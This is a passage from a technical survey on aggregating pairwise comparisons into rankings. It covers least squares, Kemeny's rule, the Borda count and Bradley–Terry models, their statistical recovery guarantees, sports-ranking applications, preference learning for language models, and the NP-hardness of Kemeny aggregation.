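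Xu and colleagues turn this idea into a rule for large graphs. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Laplacian measures how well connected the graph is, and σ² divided by this eigenvalue is the variance of the worst-measured combination of scores. At each step, they take the corresponding eigenvector, which has one entry per alternative, and compare the two alternatives whose entries differ most. In a chain, these are the two ends. The rule doesn't depend on the answers, so one can plan the whole sequence in advance, and a careless worker's early mistake can't affect which pairs are chosen later.

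The other rule uses the answers already collected to choose the next pair. It starts from a prior distribution for the scores and picks the pair whose next answer is expected to change that distribution most. This puts more comparisons on closely matched pairs, but the rule is more sensitive to early wrong answers.

Xu and colleagues tested both rules against random sampling on 16 simulated items, with noise that reversed 30–35% of the comparisons. Over 1,000 runs, the two rules performed about equally well, and both recovered the true order better than random sampling did. Both also shortened the period in which the comparison graph had loops that triangles did not fill, and so the period in which the data could contain harmonic inconsistency.

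They then drew samples from three real collections of judgements:

- 38,400 comparisons of video quality by 209 observers
- 43,266 comparisons of image quality by 328 observers
- 12,728 comparisons of the reading difficulty of 491 documents by 624 annotators

The rule that uses answers did better than random sampling on all three. On the videos, its Kendall's tau was also about 5% higher than that of Crowd-BT, an earlier sampling method based on the Bradley–Terry model. It took 18 seconds for 100 runs on one reference video, while Crowd-BT took about ten minutes. Nobody knew the videos' true scores, so the experiment measured accuracy against the result from all the comparisons. This shows how quickly a sample reproduces that result, but it would not reveal any bias in the full data.

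### Simulations on four kinds of network

Perotti (2025), in *Analysis of the inference of ratings and rankings in complex networks*, studied how least squares performs when the analyst can't choose the graph. He gave the alternatives true ratings of 0, 1, 2 and so on, added Gaussian noise to the rating difference for each compared pair, and averaged the errors over 5,000 samples. He used four networks, which were a lattice in which alternatives are compared only with those close to them in rating, a random graph, a scale-free network with a few highly connected hubs, and a small-world network (a lattice with some links rewired at random).

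On the lattice, the average error in the ratings grew roughly with the square root of the number of alternatives. This is because the standard error grows with the square root of the effective resistance, which grows with length along a chain. In the other networks, the error hardly depended on size. The error also fell as the average number of opponents rose, roughly as the −2/3 power in the random graph and the −1.3 power on the lattice. Doubling the number of opponents therefore cut the error by about 37% in the random graph and 59% on the lattice.

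The small-world results are the most useful for designing a schedule. With four opponents per alternative on average and noise of standard deviation 5, Perotti's fitted curve gives an average error of 15.9 for the pure lattice, about 9 when 1% of the links are rewired, and about 4.4 when 10% are. Replacing a few matches with ones between distant parts of a league can therefore improve the ratings considerably.

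The order was more robust to noise than the ratings. Below a certain noise level, least squares recovered the true ranking perfectly because the errors were too small to make neighbours change places. With more connections between alternatives, the ranking could withstand more noise. The alternatives here were evenly spaced, which is rare in practice, and two nearly equal ones could change places at much lower noise.

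### Swiss-system chess

Chess tournaments often have too many entrants for a round robin. In the Swiss system, everyone plays a fixed number of rounds against opponents with similar scores. A player who starts badly and recovers will probably meet weaker opponents than one who starts well and fades, yet the two can finish with the same total. Win totals also create bad incentives, and some players are said to seek an early draw or defeat to get weaker opponents.

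*On the ranking of a Swiss system chess team tournament* (Csató, 2015) recalculates the rankings of the 2011 and 2013 European team championships. Each had 38 teams and nine rounds, so only 171 of the 703 possible pairs met. When all teams have played the same number of matches, the least-squares score can be calculated in steps, starting with a team's own average margin, then adding the average for its opponents, then the average for its opponents' opponents, and so on. The order stopped changing after seven steps for 2011 and twelve for 2013.

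| Championship | Team | Official place | Least-squares place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Georgia | 13 | 27 |
| 2011 | France | 19 | 10 |
| 2013 | Azerbaijan | 1 | 2 |
| 2013 | France | 2 | 1 |
| 2013 | Slovenia | 21 | 13 |
| 2013 | Netherlands | 11 | 17 |

The clearest case for a correction is Georgia, which finished 13th in 2011 without playing any team that finished above it. The change at the top in 2013 is more debatable, because Azerbaijan had not lost a match but France had played stronger opponents.

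Csató judged the rankings by their stability, their fit to past results and their forecasts. Least squares was the most stable from round to round in 2011, and mostly in 2013 too. It also seemed to fit the matches already played best, though he doubts that the difference is statistically significant. The methods forecast the next round equally well, but the teams' pre-tournament ratings forecast the remaining matches better than any of them. He attaches little importance to forecasting, because a tournament whose ranking merely reproduced past ratings would have no purpose.

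Csató's test of fit leaves out Kemeny's rule, which would score best on it. The test counts the points that lower-ranked teams took from higher-ranked ones, and an order that minimises this number is by definition a Kemeny order for those points. *On Minimum Violations Ranking in Paired Comparisons* makes the same point about rankings that minimise the number of contradicted games. A good score for least squares therefore shows that it comes close to the Kemeny optimum.

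### The Champions League

In 2024 the Champions League replaced its groups with a single league of 36 teams, in which each team plays only eight opponents. The top eight teams go straight to the last 16, the next 16 enter a play-off, and the rest are eliminated. Research on incomplete leagues has grown rapidly since the change, according to *A probabilistic match classification model for low-scoring sports* (2026).

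Csató, Devriesere and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking matters*, ranked the first season's teams in several ways. They measured the difficulty of a team's schedule by the points its opponents earned in their other matches. Aston Villa's opponents earned 65 and Real Madrid's earned 99. Villa finished eighth with 16 points and Madrid 11th with 15. The full correction for opponents left the top three unchanged but moved Madrid up to seventh and Villa down to 15th. At the lower boundary, Celtic dropped from 21st to 25th, while GNK Dinamo, which had gone out on goal difference, rose from 25th to 21st.

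This correction solves the least-squares equations with points per match on the right-hand side. A win earns three points and a draw one, so the points are not quite margins, and the value of a draw matters a great deal. Colley's method, which Csató and colleagues also tried, counts a draw as half a win. Its equations are those of generalized row sum with ε = 0.5, applied to wins minus losses. Colley's method puts Villa seventh and Madrid 15th, so the two methods disagree about which club deserved to go through, although both correct for opponents.

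Eight matches are too few to settle such questions. In a well-mixed schedule with eight opponents each, the effective resistance between two teams is roughly 0.3, so the standard error of the gap between them is about half the difference between a win and a draw. A full round robin of 36 teams would reduce the resistance to 0.056. Csató and colleagues contrast the Champions League with the European leagues that the pandemic interrupted in 2020. Those leagues had 18 to 20 teams and had played 25 to 29 rounds, and correcting for opponents barely changed their tables. For the Champions League, they suggest using strength of schedule instead of goal difference to separate teams level on points, a modest change that is probably the most eight matches can support.

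### Predicting the next game

Barrow, Drayer and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking rankings*, made a much larger comparison of eight ranking methods, each in one version based on wins and losses and another based on point differences. They divided each season's games into 20 parts and predicted each part from the other 19. They tested whether the methods' errors differed by more than chance, first all together and then pair by pair. In all four leagues, they rejected at the 99% confidence level the hypothesis that the methods predict equally well.

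*Tournament design* (2024), a review of research on competitions, lists the best and worst methods from this study:

| League | Seasons | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| College football | 56 | Least squares | None |
| National Basketball Association | 32 | Keener's method | Win percentage |
| Major League Baseball | 112 | None | PageRank |
| College basketball | 22 | None | None |

Keener's method is an eigenvector method that weights each result by the opponent's score, and PageRank is Google's original method for ranking web pages. In college football, least squares and a method based on random walks predicted significantly better than the other methods at the 95% level. In both college sports, the methods usually predicted better with point differences than with wins and losses alone.

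One would expect least squares to do well in college football because so few pairs of teams play each other. *On Minimum Violations Ranking in Paired Comparisons* reports that 117 universities played 622 games in the 2004 season, about 11 each, which is less than a tenth of the possible pairs. The rest of the table fits this explanation less well. College basketball also has a very incomplete schedule, but no ranking method was clearly best there. In professional basketball, win percentage still came last, even though every team plays every other and schedules therefore differ little.

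A later study by Dabadghao and Vaziri (2022) compared ranking methods on the American professional leagues in football, basketball and ice hockey. *Tournament design* reports that ranking by wins and losses predicted worst in football and ice hockey and second worst in basketball, although all three leagues use it officially. An extension of a method based on Markov chains predicted best in each league. Both studies are evidence against using plain win totals to predict results, but only the college football result favours least squares in particular.

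Prediction is also an indirect test, since a method can forecast games well without ranking every team correctly. Zhou, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that real sports results have no known correct ranking to check against. They built a model that generates artificial results from a known ranking, matched it to the winning probabilities in real data, and used it to compare ordinary points tables with PageRank.

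## Which method best recovers a true order from noisy comparisons

Real sports results can't be checked against a known true order, but a statistician can assume that one exists and treat each comparison as an imperfect report of it. The natural estimate is then the maximum-likelihood order, the one that makes the observed comparisons most probable. Kemeny's rule, the Borda count and least squares each return that order under some model of how people make mistakes, so the choice between them depends largely on which mistakes are likely.

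### The same chance of error on every pair

Condorcet assumed that a voter judges any pair correctly with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that all judgements are independent. If a proposed true order agrees with G of the judgements and contradicts D of them, the probability of the data is

p^G × (1 − p)^D = p^(G + D) × ((1 − p)/p)^D

The total G + D is the same for every order, and (1 − p)/p is less than 1, so the probability is highest for the order with the fewest contradictions. Young (1988) used this argument in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* to show that the most likely order is a Kemeny order. In the five-voter profile (three ballots ABC, two BCA), ABC contradicts four judgements and BAC contradicts five, so the data are p/(1 − p) times as probable under ABC as under BAC. This ratio is 1.5 if voters are right 60% of the time and 9 if they are right 90% of the time.

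A voter who judges each pair independently can produce a cycle, which isn't a valid ballot. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, describe the usual fix, Mallows' model, in which the voter starts again until the judgements form an order. This divides the probability of every valid ballot by a constant that doesn't depend on the true order, so Kemeny's rule still gives the most likely true order.

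### The most likely winner

A voter who cares only about first place has a different question. The chance that A is best is the combined chance of all the orders that start with A, and the single most likely order may start with something else. If all six orders were equally likely before the vote, the five-voter profile gives these chances of being best:

| Accuracy p | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
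| 0.55 | 40.2% | 43.8% | 16.0% |
| 0.60 | 47.4% | 46.5% | 6.1% |
| 0.70 | 62.0% | 37.4% | 0.5% |

ABC is the most likely order in every row, but when accuracy is below about 0.594, B is the most likely winner. The two orders that start with B contradict five and six judgements, while the two that start with A contradict four and nine. When voters are nearly guessing, a few extra contradictions make an order only slightly less likely, so the two fairly good orders that start with B are together more likely than the very good one and the bad one that start with A.

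Young also showed that the Borda winner is the most likely best alternative when p is close enough to one half. If (1 − p)/p equals 1 − ε for a tiny ε, an order with D contradictions has a weight of about 1 − εD. The alternative most likely to be best is therefore the one with the fewest contradictions on average across the orders that put it first. Among all the orders that put A first, any pair that excludes A appears equally often each way round, so those pairs add the same amount to the average for every candidate. The averages differ only because of the votes against the alternative placed first, and the alternative with the fewest votes against it has the highest Borda score. If several alternatives tie for the highest score, the smaller terms left out of the approximation decide between them.

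As p approaches 1, the order with the fewest contradictions outweighs all the rest, so the most likely winner comes first in some Kemeny order. Elkind and Shah credit the general proofs of this result and the one for p near one half to Procaccia and colleagues. They think Young's original argument was flawed because his calculations seem to allow the true comparisons to form a cycle. The result for p near one half holds either way.

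How close p must be to 1/2 depends on the number of voters. With ten copies of each ballot in the example, B is the most likely winner only if p is below about 0.510, and with a hundred copies the limit falls to about 0.501. The result therefore supports the Borda count for a small panel facing a very hard question, but gives it little support for a large electorate unless the voters do barely better than chance.

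### When distant pairs are easier

Kemeny's model assumes that voters find the best and worst alternatives as hard to tell apart as two that are adjacent in the true order. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that guarantees for this model fail when even one pair has win probabilities close to 50%.

The model is easy to relax. Let L(d) be the log odds that a voter correctly judges two alternatives d places apart, and let m(i,j) be i's margin over j in votes. Every order has the same number of pairs at each distance, so the terms that ignore the margins cancel, and the most likely order maximises

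sum of m(i,j) × L(d), over all pairs with i above j

If L is the same at every distance, maximising the sum gives Kemeny's rule. If L is proportional to d, the log odds for alternatives two places apart are twice those for neighbours. Since d is the difference between two places, the sum then separates into one term for each alternative, which is its place times its total margin, multiplied by a negative constant. Sorting the alternatives by total margin, largest first, maximises this sum and gives the Borda order.

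In the five-voter profile, ABC has the value 6L(1) + L(2) and BAC has 5L(2), so BAC is more likely when L(2) is more than 1.5 times L(1). If voters judge neighbours correctly 60% of the time, BAC becomes more likely once they judge the top and bottom alternatives correctly more than about 65% of the time. In most real judgements, accuracy probably rises by more than these five points.

*Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* studies rules that assume voters compare two alternatives more accurately the further apart they are in the true order. These rules treat all alternatives alike and all voters alike, but they may not choose a Condorcet winner, and they violate local independence. The ranking they select can also change with the probabilities the analyst specifies, so the analyst needs some evidence about how accuracy rises with distance.

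### Models with scores

Places in an order are a crude measure of distance, because two neighbours may be almost equal or far apart. The Bradley–Terry model gives each alternative a strength a(i) and assumes that

probability that i beats j = a(i) / (a(i) + a(j))

so the odds of a win equal the ratio of the strengths. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives one equation for each alternative:

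wins of i = sum over j of w(i,j) × a(i) / (a(i) + a(j))

The fitted strengths thus reproduce every alternative's total wins. When every pair is compared equally often, a stronger alternative has more expected wins than a weaker one against each third opponent, and more than half the expected wins between the two, so its total is larger. Sorting by strength therefore gives the same order as sorting by total wins, which is the Borda order. For the five-voter profile, setting C's strength to 1 gives A a strength of 3.46 and B a strength of 4.69. These strengths give B a 58% chance of beating A, although A won that comparison 3:2.

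Least squares follows from a different assumption, that each comparison equals the difference of the scores plus an independent Gaussian error with the same variance σ². Averaging w(i,j) comparisons reduces the variance to σ²/w(i,j), so the log-likelihood of the scores is a constant minus

(1/2σ²) × sum over compared pairs of w(i,j) × (s(i) − s(j) − Y(i,j))²

If the errors are normal with equal variance, maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the weighted squared error. This assumption suits goal differences and ratings better than votes. A vote of +1 or −1 with average Y has variance 1 − Y², which is 0.96 for a 3:2 majority but close to zero for a pair on which nearly everyone agrees, so equal variance is a fair approximation for votes only when the margins are moderate.

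| Assumption about errors | Most likely order on complete and balanced data |
|---|---|
| Same accuracy on every pair | Kemeny |
| Log odds of a correct judgement proportional to places apart | Borda |
| Odds equal to a ratio of strengths (Bradley–Terry) | Borda |
| Differences of scores plus equal Gaussian errors | Least squares, the same as Borda |

B's 5:0 win over C has a different meaning under each model. Under equal accuracy, five voters happened to be right where only three might have been, and the size of the win is no evidence about A. Under a model with scores, the 5:0 win suggests that B is far above C. Since A beat C by only 3:2, it is also evidence that B is above A.

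### What enough data can recover

Given enough comparisons, a method can find the right order even if its model is wrong. In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014), Rajkumar and Agarwal studied when this happens, assuming each comparison is an independent draw from fixed probabilities. They proved that least squares converges to an optimal ranking if the probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model. The Borda count (averaging the win shares over pairs) and the Bradley–Terry fit converge under a strictly more general "low-noise" condition. Their own algorithm, an adaptation of the support vector machine, converges under an even more general condition.

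Least squares has a narrower guarantee because the usual version in this literature fits log odds. Unless the probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds for A over B and for B over C need not sum to the log odds for A over C. If the vote shares in the earlier example (55% for B over A, 90% for B over C and 99% for A over C) were the true chances, least squares on log odds would put A first even with unlimited data, while Kemeny's rule and the Borda count would put B first. On balanced data, least squares on win shares is the Borda count, so it has the same guarantee.

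With enough comparisons, the Borda count ranks the alternatives by their average chance of winning, so it can return the wrong order when that ranking differs from the majority order. If the shares in the five-voter profile were the true probabilities, the Borda count would return BAC from any large sample. Kemeny's rule would return ABC, because with enough comparisons of every pair it follows the majorities whenever they contain no cycles.

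Shah and Wainwright define the true order as the order of the items' average chances of winning a comparison, so they need no model of how the probabilities arise. Under strong stochastic transitivity, which holds in the Bradley–Terry model, this order matches the one the model assumes. Without it, their theorem still guarantees finding the true Borda order, but someone who thinks a Condorcet winner should rank first may not want that order.

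Their method counts each alternative's wins. (They call it Copeland's method, a name that most authors, and the studies below, use for counting the opponents an alternative beats by a majority.) Every pair has the same chance of a comparison, and each alternative takes part in about m comparisons. Let Δ be the gap between the alternatives in places k and k + 1 in their chance of beating a random opponent. Counting wins finds the top k of n alternatives with an error probability of at most 1/n^14 if

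Δ ≥ 8 × √(log n / m)

No method can do much better in general. With 1/7 in place of the 8, every method fails at least one time in seven for some win probabilities with a gap that large, even among Bradley–Terry models alone.

Counting wins is thus optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant is large. The gap required for the guarantee is 56 times the largest gap covered by the impossibility result, so the corresponding numbers of comparisons differ by a factor of 56², or about 3,100. With 500 alternatives and a gap of 0.1, the guarantee requires roughly 40,000 comparisons per alternative, while the impossibility result applies only below about 13. The theorem also assumes random sampling, so it doesn't apply when some alternatives face weaker opponents than others.

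### Where counting wins is wasteful

"Optimal" here means optimal for the hardest of all possible tables of probabilities. Kemeny's model is an easier case, but counting wins doesn't take advantage of that. Under the model, two neighbours in the true order are equally likely to beat any given third alternative, so only their direct comparisons help to separate them. A win total also includes all their other comparisons, which add only noise when separating the two.

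With 100 alternatives and p = 0.6, about 96 comparisons of each pair put the direct result between two neighbours two standard deviations from a tie. Separating their expected win totals equally well takes about 4,800 comparisons of each pair. Shah and Wainwright's own bound shows the same weakness in counting wins. Under this model, the comparisons needed in total to recover the complete order of n alternatives grow as n³ log n when counting wins, but only as about n² log n when taking the majority on each pair.

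In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) studied Kemeny's rule when each pair is compared only once and each comparison is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ. They proved that, with high probability, the Kemeny order is close to the true one. The total number of places by which alternatives move grows only in proportion to n, and no alternative moves by more than a constant multiple of log n. Nobody can expect to recover the exact order from such data, because only one noisy comparison separates each pair of neighbours.

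The proof starts with an order that disagrees with the truth on d pairs. Such an order can do at least as well as the true order only if at least half of those d comparisons are wrong, which has probability at most exp(−2dγ²). There are many wrong orders, but few enough lie within a moderate distance of the truth that the sum of these probabilities is still tiny once the number of misordered pairs exceeds some multiple of n. If the Kemeny order puts a single alternative m places too low, moving it back must not improve the order, so roughly half of its comparisons with the alternatives in between must be wrong. The probability of that falls exponentially with m.

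Counting wins does much worse on these data. With 10,000 alternatives and p = 0.75, an alternative's total has a standard deviation of about 43 wins, while moving up one place in the true order adds only half a win on average. The typical error is therefore about 87 places, and it grows with the square root of n, the number of alternatives, whereas the average error under Kemeny's rule stays bounded.

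However, the theorem is of little use for short lists. With p = 0.6, the constant in the proof allows an average error of nearly 1,300 places, so the bound is uninformative unless a list has thousands of entries. In *Sorting from Noisy Information*, Braverman and Mossel (2009) extended the result to complete ballots drawn from Mallows' model.

With N randomly chosen comparisons instead of one for every pair, the order becomes less precise in proportion. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) presents a method that keeps every alternative within a multiple of

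(n²/N) × log n × log log n

places of its true position, provided N is at least a multiple of n log n. Apart from the logarithms, no method can do better. The method is not Kemeny's rule, but its guarantee requires Kemeny's assumption that every pair is equally hard.

### Simulations with a known answer

Shah and Wainwright tested counting wins with 500 simulated alternatives, of which each method had to find the best 125. They compared it with Spectral MLE, a method that fits the Bradley–Terry model. Both were perfect in all 50 trials when the data came from the Bradley–Terry model or Thurstone's. The results separated when the data broke the model:

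- One alternative always beat a fixed quarter of the others and always lost to the rest. Spectral MLE could not identify the top 125.
- The probabilities satisfied strong stochastic transitivity but came from no set of scores. Spectral MLE often failed.
- Two groups of judges had opposite preferences. Spectral MLE often failed again.

Counting wins succeeded in every trial of all three simulations. The simulations had enough comparisons to meet or nearly meet the theorem's conditions, so they mainly test Spectral MLE's robustness. When Shah and Wainwright gave both methods far too little data from a Bradley–Terry model, counting wins still made fewer errors than Spectral MLE.

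They also used three sets of comparisons made by paid online workers, for which the true order was known. The workers compared distances between cities (16 items, 408 comparisons, 17% wrong), the pitch of piano keys (10 items, 265 comparisons, 20% wrong) and the number of spelling mistakes in texts (8 items, 184 comparisons, 40% wrong). Counting wins recovered the top quarter more accurately than Spectral MLE on all three sets, though the results for spelling fluctuated a lot.

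Neither experiment included Kemeny's rule. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) compared it with the Borda count, least squares on log odds, the Bradley–Terry fit and several other methods. To make the task difficult, the simulation gave each judge a complete ranking but revealed only the comparison between the items in two fixed places, such as first and second.

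This kind of gap can shrink or widen the margins. Suppose A, B and C have strengths 14, 5 and 1, and each judge reveals only the top two. B would beat C 83% of the time if judges revealed their full rankings, but wins only 56% of the comparisons the analyst sees, because C appears only when a judge ranks it in the top two. A's share of wins against C falls from 93% to 76%. If the judges revealed only first and last place instead, A's share against C would rise to 98%. But Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues proved that the favourite in each pair stays the same if the rankings come from the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to complete rankings. Kemeny's rule and Copeland's method therefore converge to the right order. The researchers expected the same of most of the other methods but had not proved it.

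Without that model, missing comparisons can make the recovered order badly wrong. Suppose 80% of judges rank A, B, C, 10% rank B, C, A and 10% rank C, B, A. If each judge reveals only how they order their second and third choices, A loses every comparison it appears in, although 80% of judges put it first.

The simulations used three, four, five or seven alternatives and averaged the Kendall tau distance from the true order over 500 runs per setting:

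| Source of the rankings | Better than the rest | Weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | Bradley–Terry, by a little | Kemeny's rule, visibly so, and more with more alternatives |
| Mallows | Copeland's method, by a wide margin | Bradley–Terry, which dropped visibly |

These results mostly fit the theory, since each model favours methods that share its assumptions. Kemeny's rule did not come first under Mallows' model, although it gives the most likely order under that model when ballots are complete. Here the ballots were incomplete, and the revealed places made some pairs appear far more often than others. A version of Kemeny's rule that counted each majority once, whatever its size, did significantly better than the ordinary version.

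Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues took 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and kept one comparison from each person. Across 100 repetitions, all the methods did about equally well, and all did better when the comparison was a random pair than when it always came from the same two positions in each person's ranking. They measured each method against its own ranking of the full data, so the experiment tests how well a method handles missing comparisons, not which ranking of sushi is right. The way the comparisons were collected mattered more than the choice of method, which is probably the most useful result for anyone planning a survey.

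### When the noise model leaves out real loops

All these recovery results assume that loops are accidental, or at least that they don't affect the target order. Okahara and colleagues, whose model estimates the loops along with the scores, simulated ten alternatives with real loops and 20 comparisons of each pair, then checked how often 95% intervals contained the true value. For the log odds on individual pairs, the intervals did so 92% of the time under their model but only 36% of the time under an ordinary Bayesian Bradley–Terry model. The ordinary model was therefore badly overconfident about which alternative would win a given comparison, but its intervals for the differences between scores were quite reliable, containing the true value 92% of the time.

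An analysis of 10,693 fights among ten canaries shows how large real loops can be. Loops made up about 43% of the squared size of the estimated log odds. Males usually dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates. Sex and mating explained about 82% of the gradient component but only 34% of the loops. Every draw from the fitted model violated even weak stochastic transitivity, and with a strict limit on errors the ranking put all ten birds in a single block. More data would not help, because the birds have no complete order to recover.

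### Judges with different preferences

People may also share no common order of preference even when nobody has made a mistake. *Optimal Voting Rules* (Young 1995) distinguishes Condorcet's view that voting pools information about a correct answer from the modern view that it combines different values. If the three ABC voters and two BCA voters want different things, the Bradley–Terry strengths still summarise their votes but no longer estimate anything true of each voter. The fitted 58% chance that B beats A then poorly describes a group in which 60% prefer A.

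The same problem arises in training language models. Developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers, fit one set of scores to the pooled choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In 2023 Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved, in *Distributional Preference Learning*, that when the choices depend on something missing from the data, such as who the judge is, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count. This happens because the fit reproduces total wins, as explained above for balanced data. In one of their examples, most users of a college-advice chatbot come from well-off families and prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, even though some users badly need them. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores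 for each answer, so that a wide range shows disagreement that a single score would hide.

Later work found further problems with the pooled fit. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang showed in 2025 that adding near-copies of some answers can change the learned scores considerably, much as adding similar candidates can change the result of a Borda election. They proposed giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that when the scores must be a linear function of an answer's features, the fit can rank an answer above one that every judge prefers to it.

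## The cost of computing each ranking

All three methods can work from the same pairwise tallies, but they need very different amounts of computing. The Borda count takes one pass over the ballots and then a sort. With 1,000 voters and 100 alternatives, the pass takes 100,000 additions.

Least squares takes about as much computation as the Borda count on complete and balanced data, where each score is an average margin. On other data, it requires solving the normal equations, one for each alternative. Most of their coefficients are zero when the comparison graph is sparse. With 1,000 alternatives and 5,000 compared pairs, only 11,000 of the million coefficients are nonzero. Iterative solvers multiply the coefficient matrix by a trial set of scores at every step, which takes about 11,000 multiplications. They need more steps when the graph is poorly connected, as in a long chain. Even a solver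 that didn't skip the zeros would need only a few hundred million operations, which a laptop can do in under a second.

Kemeny's rule selects the best of the n! possible orders of n alternatives. Ten alternatives have 3.6 million orders and 20 have 2.4 × 10¹⁸, but a program doesn't have to try them all. The votes contradicted by placing x last in a group depend only on which other alternatives are in the group, not on their order. A program can therefore find the best order for every small group first and use the results to order larger groups. For 20 alternatives this takes about 10 million steps. But the number of groups doubles with each additional alternative, so 50 alternatives have about 10¹⁵ groups.

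### From many voters to four

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. "Fast" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny order is NP-hard. The proof, as Peters explains it, starts from minimum feedback arc set, the problem of reversing as few arrows as possible in a directed graph so that no cycle remains. Each arrow from x to y becomes two ballots. One ranks x first, y second and the other candidates below them in any order. The other ballot ranks those candidates first, in the opposite order, followed by x and then y. Together, the two ballots tie every pair except x and y. Such ballots can turn any set of arrows into an election, so a fast method for Kemeny's rule would also solve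 the arrow problem quickly.

This construction needs two voters for every arrow. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that four voters are enough to make the problem hard. Bachmeier and colleagues later gave a simple explanation. Inserting an extra alternative in the middle of every arrow leaves the answer unchanged, and four ballots can produce any graph of that form. With two voters the problem is easy, because either ballot is itself a Kemeny order.

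Hardness was more difficult to prove for odd numbers of voters. An odd number of voters can't tie on a pair, so every pair has an arrow, whereas the earlier proofs need pairs without one. In 1992 Bang-Jensen and Thomassen asked whether the arrow problem stays NP-hard when every pair has an arrow. It does, and this was proved in 2006. In 2019 Bachmeier and colleagues proved hardness for seven voters. The same follows for every larger odd number, since adding two exactly opposite ballots changes no margin. Among odd numbers, only three and five voters remained unsettled.

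### Three voters

Two papers independently settled both cases in July 2026, one by Peters and the other Madarasi's *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. Both papers start from the maximum cut problem, which asks how to divide the points of a graph into two sides so that as many edges as possible run between the sides.

Peters's proof uses six alternatives and the ballots AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF as a kind of switch. Every pair splits 2:1. The majorities follow the alphabet, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Any order overturns at least three majorities, and only two orders, ABCDEF and DAEBFC, overturn exactly three. The construction then works as follows:

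1. Each point of the graph gets its own switch. ABCDEF means that the point is on the left, and DAEBFC that it is on the right.
2. A large block of alternatives replaces each letter, so that breaking a switch costs more than anything else in the election could save.
3. Each edge adds two more alternatives. One is cheaper to place if at least one end of the edge is on the left, and the other if at least one end is on the right. Both are cheap only when the edge runs between the two sides.
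4. Every such edge therefore lowers the total number of disagreements by the same amount, and a Kemeny order reveals a maximum cut.

The rest of the proof shows that three ballots can produce all these majorities. An AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, found a version for five voters in under seven hours and one for three voters in about four more. Peters then simplified the proof with the help of AI models and had it checked in Lean, a proof assistant.

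Madarasi also found that two related tasks are hard even with only three voters. The first is to decide whether a given alternative A comes first in some Kemeny order. To confirm that it does, one must find an order with A on top and show that no other order does better. The problem is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ, so it is among the hardest problems that can be solved quickly given the answers to a single batch of NP questions.

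Checking whether a proposed order is optimal under Kemeny's rule is coNP-complete. A better order would quickly prove the proposal wrong, but if the proposal is right, there is probably no short proof of that in general. Anyone can check a Borda count by adding up the points again, or a least-squares fit by putting the scores into the normal equations.

A Kemeny ranking is easy to compute when every majority is larger than two thirds, because the majorities then contain no cycle. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. More than a third of the voters hold both preferences and so rank A above C. Fewer than two thirds can then rank C above A, so A must beat C. Sorting the candidates by majorities therefore gives the only Kemeny order. Majorities of exactly two thirds can form cycles, and every pair in the hard three-voter elections splits 2:1.

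The results also apply to the statistical version of the problem, so finding the most likely true order under Mallows' model is NP-hard with three ballots. Lederer and colleagues had shown that squared Kemeny is NP-hard with four voters, and Peters notes that their proof can now be adapted to three.

### The part of the data that causes the difficulty

The Borda count and Kemeny's rule both come from maximising agreement with the margins, but the Borda count is easy to compute and Kemeny's rule is hard. Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, traced the difference to the cyclic component. He considered a family of rules in which each ballot sorts the alternatives into j levels and the result sorts them into k levels. Each rule picks the result with the largest agreement total, which is the sum of the margins of higher alternatives over lower ones.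 Approval voting, the Borda count and Kemeny's rule are all special cases.

If the margins have no cyclic component, sorting by Borda score gives the best order. Two-level ballots, such as the right-or-wrong mathematics answers, never produce a cyclic component, because each margin is exactly the difference between two approval totals.

A result with only two levels is also easy to find, for another reason. A loop of preferences that leaves the top level must return to it, so it has as many steps down as up. These cancel, and the cyclic component has no effect on the result. For the five-voter profile (three ballots ABC, two BCA), the best division into two levels puts A and B, whose Borda scores are above average, over C. Since A and B share a level, the dispute about their order does not arise.

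With three levels, the steps around a loop need not cancel, because the loop can go down two levels in two steps and return to the top in one. Such a loop adds to the agreement total, and choosing which loops should do so is as hard as maximum cut. Zwicker proved that the problem is NP-hard even when the margins are purely cyclic. He gives the example of a hiring committee that wants to sort applicants into strong, reserve and unsuitable. Sorting them into two groups would be easy, but using three is NP-hard if the members' own ballots have three or more levels.

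A cyclic component doesn't always make Kemeny's rule hard to compute. In the five-voter profile, it accounts for 31% of the squared margins, but the majorities have no cycle, so they give the Kemeny order directly. The ordinary rule can be hard to compute only when loops are strong enough to create majority cycles. In Peters's six-alternative switch, the cyclic component accounts for 76% of the squared margins.

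### How exact solvers work

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and most elections are far from it. The standard exact method is integer programming. Each pair of alternatives x and y has a variable, equal to 1 if x is above y and 0 if not, and a constraint rules out each possible cycle of three. With 100 alternatives, there are 4,950 variables and 323,400 constraints. The solver first allows fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the number of disagreements. If the solution contains only zeros and ones, it is a Kemeny order.

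Fixing the order of some pairs in advance can avoid much of the work of finding a Kemeny ranking. If every alternative in a group beats every alternative outside it, the extended Condorcet criterion places the whole group above the rest. Phung and Hamel use a stronger test that also works inside a cycle. It fixes x above y when the majority for x over y is so large that placing other alternatives between them could not make up for ranking y above x.

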